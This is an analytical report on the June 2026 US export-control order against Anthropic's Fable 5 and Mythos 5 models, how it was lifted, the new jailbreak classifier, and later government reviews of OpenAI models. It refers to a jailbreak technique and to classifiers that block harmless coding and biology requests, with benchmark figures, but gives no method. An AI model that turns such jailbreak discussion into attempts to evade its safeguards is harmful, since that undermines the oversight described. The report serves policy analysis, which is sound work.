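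If Cohere's customer count grew 20-fold while its recurring revenue grew about 2.7-fold, the average customer was paying roughly an eighth as much as a year earlier. That would fit many companies signing small contracts to have a fallback ready, but it would also fit ordinary sales of a new product. Sacra credits the growth to new and expanded contracts after Cohere launched North, its platform for AI agents. The customers Cohere has named include Bell Canada, Fujitsu and the bank RBC. At least Fujitsu and RBC were not new customers leaving Anthropic, since Sacra lists both among the large customers whose multi-year contracts already supported Cohere's revenue.

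Mistral's revenue figures also cannot show whether sales sped up in June. In September, Mensch said the company was on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, according to Gear Live (2026). That would be an increase of about $600 million in ten months, compared with $380 million in the year to February. But a fast-growing company could plausibly manage this without the order, and these figures are only for February and December.

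Any of three things would be better evidence than Cohere's enquiries or the funding rounds: a named customer that replaced Fable 5 with another model and kept the replacement after 1 July, a public tender that excluded suppliers whose service a foreign government could cut off, or a breakdown of AI use by country before and after June.

### Why many customers stayed

Customers who wanted the strongest model had few alternatives to American suppliers. Birchall wrote in June that no European AI company came close to the scale of the leading American laboratories, and that Mistral still trailed them on the most advanced models. The best public models were still American at the end of 2026.

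Fable 5 also returned on 1 July, less than three weeks after it became unavailable. A large company may need months to test a new model, check its security and connect it to internal software. Most companies that began this work on 15 June would have regained access to Fable 5 before they finished. They could still complete the work in case they lost access again, but an emergency no longer justified the cost.

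Anthropic's results show no sign that customers left in large numbers. Its worldwide revenue rose by 45% between the second and third quarters. There could still have been losses in particular countries, but the company started from a strong position abroad. Before the end of June, it had said that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. When Anthropic went public in November, Gomez congratulated it and wrote that a successful listing "is good for everyone", adding that he hoped it would support "a healthy community of competitors". Gomez was unsure when Cohere would go public, and the company was concentrating on acquisitions, with four in Europe during the year, according to *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (Riehl, 2026).

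Not every job requires the best model, so the alternatives have a large market. Asplund considered Mistral and Cohere competitive for ordinary business tasks. A bank that sorts customer letters could probably use either one with little noticeable difference. But the alternatives offer the least protection where a cutoff would do the most harm. The French council singled out the loss of advanced cybersecurity models such as Mythos as a serious vulnerability for Europe, and European companies could not buy an equally capable model to keep under their own control.

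Some decisions made in response to the order may take longer to appear. Governments plan large purchases years ahead, and Cohere's biggest customers sign multi-year contracts. A ministry that decided in June to avoid depending on a single American provider might still be using Claude in December because its contract had not expired.

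## How was the order lifted, and on what terms?

The Commerce Department lifted the order in two steps, on 26 and 30 June. By the second step, Anthropic had blocked the technique described in Amazon's report and promised the government earlier access to future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement.

### Two weeks of talks

Officials and Anthropic met on 15 June, three days after the order, but did not reach an agreement. CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part, and Lutnick dialed in from the G7 summit in France, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, which summarizes a Wired report. The Commerce Department was willing to let Fable 5 return for consumers if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concerns, but the two sides still disagreed about whether those concerns were valid.

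The mood improved that week. Trump told Axios (2026) that Amodei had struck him as "nice" and "smart" at the G7 summit. By 19 June the two sides were reportedly working on standards for evaluating jailbreaks, which they could agree on even if they never agreed about Amazon's finding.

Trump did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry. The administration had already threatened to use it in the Pentagon dispute. "I have the power to use a lot of things," Trump said, but he was not sure he would have to.

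Anthropic also changed who represented it in the talks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks, who said that Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped to reduce friction. Lutnick had sent the order to Amodei, but he addressed both letters relaxing it to Brown. According to the same people, officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns. No public account explains how officials would decide whether Anthropic had done so.

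### The 26 June letter

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He listed those partners in Annex A. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to those organizations, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report on the letter, said the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. A source in a Reuters report carried by Hiru News said many were already members of Project Glasswing. But Wingrove and Metz noted that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through the program earlier in June. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American, and its foreign partners had to wait.

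The table shows how the three letters would have applied to some imaginary users.

| User and model | License needed from 12 June? | From 26 June? | From 30 June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American engineer in Ohio, either model | No | No | No |
| Indian engineer on a temporary visa at a listed US power company, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| The same engineer, Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic researcher on a temporary visa, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
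| Security team at a Japanese bank that is not on the list, Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

The letter exempted the listed organizations' foreign staff from the order, so Anthropic could give everyone at those organizations access to the model without checking citizenship. Most coverage described the letter as permission for the organizations to use the model, but their American staff in the United States had never needed permission.

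Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick did not mention it in the letter, and he wrote that his other requirements "remain in effect until further notice", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Oddly, this meant an Anthropic researcher on a visa could now use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but the company still needed a license to let the same researcher use Fable 5.

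Freeing Mythos 5 first made some sense. Axios reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", and officials could see who would receive Mythos 5, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The "appropriate safeguards" Lutnick mentioned were probably the vetting of users, since Anthropic had lifted Mythos 5's classifiers against cyber misuse. Diversion risk does not explain the treatment of Anthropic's own staff, because the same people would be using either model.

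Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. The government did not explain how it had chosen the organizations. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Reuters that "no one knows how these companies are picked". Companies left off the list had no published standard to meet and no known way to appeal.

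Kate Koren, a former Commerce official who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the letter "a practical interim step". She warned that the longer US companies went without a system for releasing new models widely, the more likely China was to catch up. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) thought the letter did little to settle whether export controls suit a model that stays on American servers. Lutnick had expressly exempted deemed exports for the listed organizations, so the department was still assuming that a foreigner who uses the model inside the United States receives an export.

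### The 30 June letter

Four days later Lutnick withdrew all the controls in the order. Anthropic no longer needed a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports.

In a post on X, quoted by Fox Business, Lutnick based the decision to lift the order on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. By his account the risk had fallen since 12 June, and he did not concede that the order had been a mistake. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary arrangement.

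According to the letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these commitments from a copy seen by Reuters. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter for the New York Times, add that the cooperation would cover standards.

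The reference to future models extended the understanding beyond the letter of 26 June. In the passages that reporters quoted from that letter, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for the "Covered Models", meaning Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Lutnick reserved the right to consider "reimposing a license requirement, should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The first condition is broad enough that Anthropic could keep all its commitments and still face a new order, for example if officials became more worried about China or someone found another jailbreak.

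The legal force of the commitments is less clear. When BIS grants a license with conditions, an exporter who breaks them can face penalties. Here there was no longer a license to carry conditions, and the only consequence mentioned in the published extracts for breaking the commitments is a new license requirement. That requirement would raise the same doubts about whether answering a prompt is an export, though Anthropic would again have to comply before contesting it.

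### The return of service

Anthropic had already begun reconnecting the Annex A organizations to Mythos 5 on 26 June. On 1 July it restored Fable 5 worldwide in its chat app, API, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud customers got Fable 5 back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, had no firm date for expanded access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on this, although the license requirement had ended and it could legally have served all of them. In practice, the government kept some say over who used Mythos 5 after its formal control ended. Anthropic may have accepted this as part of its new commitments, or to avoid another dispute like the one over the South Korean carrier.

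Access widened with later versions. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program, and life scientists through a similar program. Anthropic still vetted the organizations.

Anthropic also changed how much Fable 5 usage its subscriptions included several times. At first, it let most paying subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage on the model until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. It then extended that period to 12 July. From 20 July it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its Max and Team Premium plans, at half of their limits, and gave users of the cheaper plans a one-time $100 credit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the original plan to a shortage of computing capacity and the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, neither of which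 had much to do with the order.

### The improved classifier

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognize and block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it worked closely with the government on the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

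That figure is for one known technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists new ones. In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it expected people to find more jailbreaks, including some narrow harmful ones. It opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit jailbreaks. It also began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately if anyone confirmed the most severe kind of jailbreak.

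Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would stop more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 would answer them instead. It did not publish how many more. Harmless requests can resemble an attacker's. A developer fixing a login page might ask why it crashes on long passwords, and an attacker looking for a way in might ask almost the same thing.

Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional tasks, compared Fable 5 before and after its return.

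| Mercor's test | Original Fable 5 | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging from the kind of data live systems produce | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Software integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Professional services work by AI agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The loss was almost entirely in debugging, which fits Anthropic's warning. Mercor blamed the added safeguards but noted that Fable 5 had kept its lead. The difference in the agents' work was well within the margin of error. A consultant writing a report would probably not have noticed the new classifier, but an engineer debugging a live system might have suspected that the model had changed.

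### Complaints and later changes

it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* described early complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the safety filters were blocking many software development tasks. Other users objected that Fable 5 would not answer basic questions about biology.

The biology complaints, by contrast, stemmed from a broad block that Anthropic had built in before the order. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on 7 August, Anthropic explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the rules for what the classifier should allow, with advice from outside experts, and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms or lab results now got through, but those about virology, toxicology and drug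 design still went to a weaker model.

Cybersecurity users were still waiting for a comparable improvement in the autumn. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic told them to expect "high fallback rates" even for routine security tasks. It also warned that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so code that a developer didn't write can still trigger a block.

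Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that its cybersecurity classifiers were still stopping harmless requests more often than its others in September, more than two months after it had promised to refine them "over the coming weeks". The company charged for some requests that it blocked before the model had produced any output, but only in biology, distillation and language model development, where it said false alarms were rarest as of September. It did not charge for blocked cybersecurity requests.

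### Four commitments to the government

Anthropic published its own list of promises on 30 June, in more detail than the quoted parts of Lutnick's letter.

1. **Testing before release.** The government gets expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Officials can test both before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
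2. **Sharing safeguard failures.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give the government its reports on malicious users before publishing them.
3. **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities in AI security and provide a "significant" amount of computing power.
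4. **A common industry standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on voluntary requirements for security and testing, and contribute its own tests and tools.

The list does not specify how early officials get a model, how much computing power they receive or how quickly Anthropic must report a jailbreak. It also gives the government no formal power to stop a release, although the threat of another order could have much the same effect.

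Anthropic wrote that the commitments combined existing work with new proposals, and that it had been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years. The early access resembles the voluntary arrangement in the executive order of 2 June, which Anthropic said it had helped the government develop. Sharing new safeguards for testing and setting aside teams for the government's priorities look more like new commitments. Anthropic also wanted the resulting rules written into law and applied equally to all leading developers, which the Commerce Department could not promise.

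### A safety improvement or a set of concessions?

Fable 5 was harder to misuse in one known way after the order than before it. Government pressure likely led Anthropic to adopt a stricter classifier than it would have chosen, and without that pressure it might well have left the gap open. Anthropic regarded the behavior as routine defensive work, so it had little reason of its own to accept more false alarms, and officials had rejected its first changes.

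The stricter classifier probably did little to stop attackers from doing what Amazon's researchers did. When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it, and Anthropic says that model could produce the same results. Any larger safety gain depends on whether the researchers' technique could have given attackers access to abilities unique to Mythos-class models, which is still unknown. The drawbacks for programmers are better documented and roughly match what Moussouris had predicted.

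The government also compromised. By the end of June, the department had accepted safeguards with a high success rate against one technique, instead of the unbreakable ones that officials had reportedly demanded at first. There is no public account of the government having finished hardening its own systems, which one official had also made a condition.

A classifier was enough to deal with Amazon's technique, but Anthropic also promised staff, computing power, access to future models and early intelligence about malicious users. It had reasons to settle unrelated to whether the government was right about the danger. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the company's share listing. The settlement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had come to agree with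 the government about the flaw.

Still, the terms were only partly concessions, because Amodei had called for mandatory testing, though under a law with protections that the June settlement lacked. Based on the public evidence, the order improved safeguards slightly, with significant drawbacks, and gave the government considerably more influence over Anthropic's releases.

The legal basis for that influence is uncertain. In their August letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office, five senators wrote that the department and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view". They asked which law allows officials to specify changes to a model when the alternative is an export control, and how officials keep a record of such changes under federal transparency laws. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

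## How has the US government handled new AI models since?

The order has served mainly as a threat of similar restrictions on other models. Two weeks after it, officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model but did not require a license. In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS could limit the spread of other models if developers avoided the government's voluntary testing. Officials had planned much of that testing before June, and the administration insists that no developer needs its permission to release a model.

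### The GPT-5.6 release

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. The source did not mention a jailbreak, so the model's abilities alone seem to have been enough to prompt the request.

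OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before. According to the same report, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, the day Lutnick let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) described a process in which OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that the government individually approved each of about 20 partners.

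OpenAI went along with the request but wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits, which it considered the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI said that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "critical", the highest level of cyber risk on the company's scale. Officials were asking for limits on Sol even though OpenAI considered it safe enough to sell widely within weeks.

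CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the term "green light", saying in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

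The official was right about the law, since OpenAI did not need a license. But officials had approved the first customers, and Lutnick reportedly wanted the government to approve the model itself. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had already told Fortune that the government was turning its existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball called the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also reported critics' concern that a company the government rules against has no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal.

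### Questions from Congress

While Fable 5 was still offline, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he planned to treat other developers the same way. Their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), came from Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans. It contained 12 questions, several of which bear on later models:

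- Did other public models, including open-weight ones, have the ability that worried the department, and had it tested them all against the same standard?
- Which government bodies, contractors or outside testers had produced the technical evaluations?
- What criteria would lead the department to withdraw the license requirement, and who would decide?
- Had the department sent similar letters to other AI developers, or did it intend to?
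- If it wanted to apply the control generally, would it publish a rule and take comments first?

The members asked for a response by 26 June and offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting. In July, Kessler addressed some of the same points in public at a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

When Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's reported warning to the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global, and attributed it to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done that evaluation, and he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. This partly answered who had evaluated the model, but he did not describe the findings. Press accounts of the days before the order instead gave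 the NSA the main role in checking Amazon's results.

Kessler also said that BIS had not consulted other departments because it does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. When a company applies for an export license, by contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. The letter lets BIS act quickly, but it also lets one department restrict a model before the others have agreed that it is dangerous.

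Ami Bera, a Democrat who praised Anthropic's cooperation, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers who bypassed the voluntary testing in the 2 June executive order now knew this. His reply linked voluntary testing and export controls, two policies the administration otherwise kept separate. The order does not change export control powers, so Kessler could present them as the alternative to voluntary testing without contradicting its text.

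Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through public rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. But when Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

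Outsiders cannot easily tell whether BIS has sent letters to other developers, because it sends is-informed letters in confidence. The public might learn of another one only if the company disclosed it, as Anthropic did. OpenAI, Axios and Fortune all described the limits on GPT-5.6 as a request, and none mentioned a letter. The remote access rule that BIS published in November applies to chips, not models.

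### The voluntary testing framework

A White House official said the voluntary testing framework was ready by the executive order's deadline of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff went through the finished framework at the White House with those three companies as well as Meta, Nvidia and others.

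The administration decided not to publish the framework. The executive order had classified the tests of cyber abilities and the threshold for which models count, but not the framework itself. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people at the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the most detail.

- **Covered models.** The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
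- **Open-weight models.** These are outside the framework, which expressly does not restrict them after release.
- **The review.** It can last up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.
- **Security.** Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

Employees' access would also be limited during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a company that uses a new model to write its own software before launch might have to stop for up to a month, so the review would cost it more than a delay in sales alone.

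Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) said the White House had not announced any agreements. Both reports can be true if the companies agreed privately.

Excluding open-weight models fits a voluntary scheme, but it leaves out some of the models that most worry US policymakers. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never the right tool for open Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). American developers of open models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review, but customers might prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

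Most of the criticism was about secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal AI rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public could see and question its decisions.

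The framework is meant to cover which "trusted partners" get early access to a model, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who they would be or whether any foreign government would qualify. Because of this secrecy, a Japanese bank or a British agency that lost access to Mythos 5 in June could not tell from the framework whether it would have to wait again.

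### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through the government's review before its release in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had itself chosen to slow the release to add safety tests.

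In an on-stage interview with Lutnick at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Altman called the government's review a "productive process". He stressed that it was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after launch | Before launch | Before launch |
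| What it did | Required a license for foreign access | Asked for a limited release | Reviewed the model with OpenAI's consent |
| First users | The public for Fable 5, selected partners for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners approved by the government | Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access program |
| Effect on wider access | Controls lasted 18 days | General release 13 days after the preview | Paying customers due to get it within days |
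| Penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties | None announced | None announced |

The table shows the government shifting from orders to requests, and acting before launches rather than after them. A delay is better for customers than losing a model they already use. But there are only three cases, and officials might have treated Astra more gently because OpenAI had already slowed it down.

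Much less is public about the newest models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again made the version with strong safeguards available to everyone, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It is not publicly known whether officials tested the two models first or asked for changes. Under its June commitments, Anthropic should have offered early access if the models significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, because the review Altman described was of the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

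### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon, whose researchers' report led to the June order, did not sign. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

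Unlike the testing framework, which covers individual models before their release, the accord covers how a company supervises itself. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

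The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

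The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about a finding that neither had published. An auditor could help with that problem, but would need to examine specific safeguard failures and report to someone besides the company that pays for the audit, and the published deadlines do not require either.

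### What was already under way before the order

Several of these measures originated before the order. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A draft of the executive order from later that month called for developers to share models at least 90 days before release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The final text reduced this to at most 30 days. The written terms of the framework that companies saw in August were therefore less demanding than what officials had wanted before the dispute with Anthropic.

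A source told Axios that OpenAI had also been working with the administration on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic shut off its models. The government would probably have done some review of that model anyway. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the August framework was expected to mirror evaluations already in progress.

It is harder to say whether officials would have asked OpenAI to restrict its first customers without the June order. The executive order had already provided for developers and officials to choose trusted partners together, and Anthropic had voluntarily limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. But the framework did not exist yet in June, and OpenAI plainly disliked the arrangement. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati wrote in The Information that the showdown with Anthropic had created a "new normal" for companies about to release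 advanced models. The June order probably made OpenAI more willing to accept a request it might otherwise have resisted.

The September accord is less closely connected to the order. Its commitments on auditors and board committees do not address foreign access, and none of the coverage of the accord links it to the order. The clearest consequence of the order is Kessler's warning, because before 12 June no developer had reason to think BIS would use export controls against a model that customers were already using.

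### How voluntary is the testing?

Developers can legally refuse to submit a model under the framework. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which could matter to any company that sells to federal agencies or needs permits for data centers. Testing can also help the companies themselves, because government testers can find weaknesses that a developer has missed, as UK AISI did with Fable 5.

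A company that released a closed model as capable as GPT-6 Astra without telling officials would break no rule. But if officials then learned of a jailbreak, Lutnick could send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received, with immediate effect. The company could argue in court that answering a prompt is not an export, and it might well win. In the meantime, it would have to cut off its foreign users, and probably everyone else if it could not tell which users were foreign.

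An order like the one in June can disrupt a company more than a review does, even if it is shorter. Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks, and a review can take up to 30 days, but a company can plan for a review and do its own final testing at the same time. An order comes without warning, has no fixed end and takes away a product that customers have started to use. Anthropic also had to describe the June restrictions to investors and make new commitments to the government before it got its models back.

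The threat is weaker against a developer that can verify its users' location and legal status, because that company could keep serving Americans at home. It is weaker still against someone who has already published a model's weights. Using the threat also has drawbacks for the government, which security experts, allies and members of both parties criticized in June.

Cooperating with the government does not guarantee protection from an order either. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the order came three days after the release. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a completed review now protects a company from a later order. If it does not, developers have to keep officials satisfied even after the review, with no published standard to follow.

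The few American companies with closed models at the level of Mythos 5 therefore find it hard to refuse the testing, even though it is formally voluntary. Altman's "of course" is consistent with this, although he also said he valued working closely with safety institutes in several countries.

Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a September Financial Times report cited in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The decision caused concern in the British government. Anthropic may have had reasons unrelated to legal pressure, but Britain, unlike the US, had not forced it to take a model offline three months earlier. A clearer test of the American system would be a case in which a leading US developer turned down a review, released its model anyway and heard nothing further from the Commerce Department.
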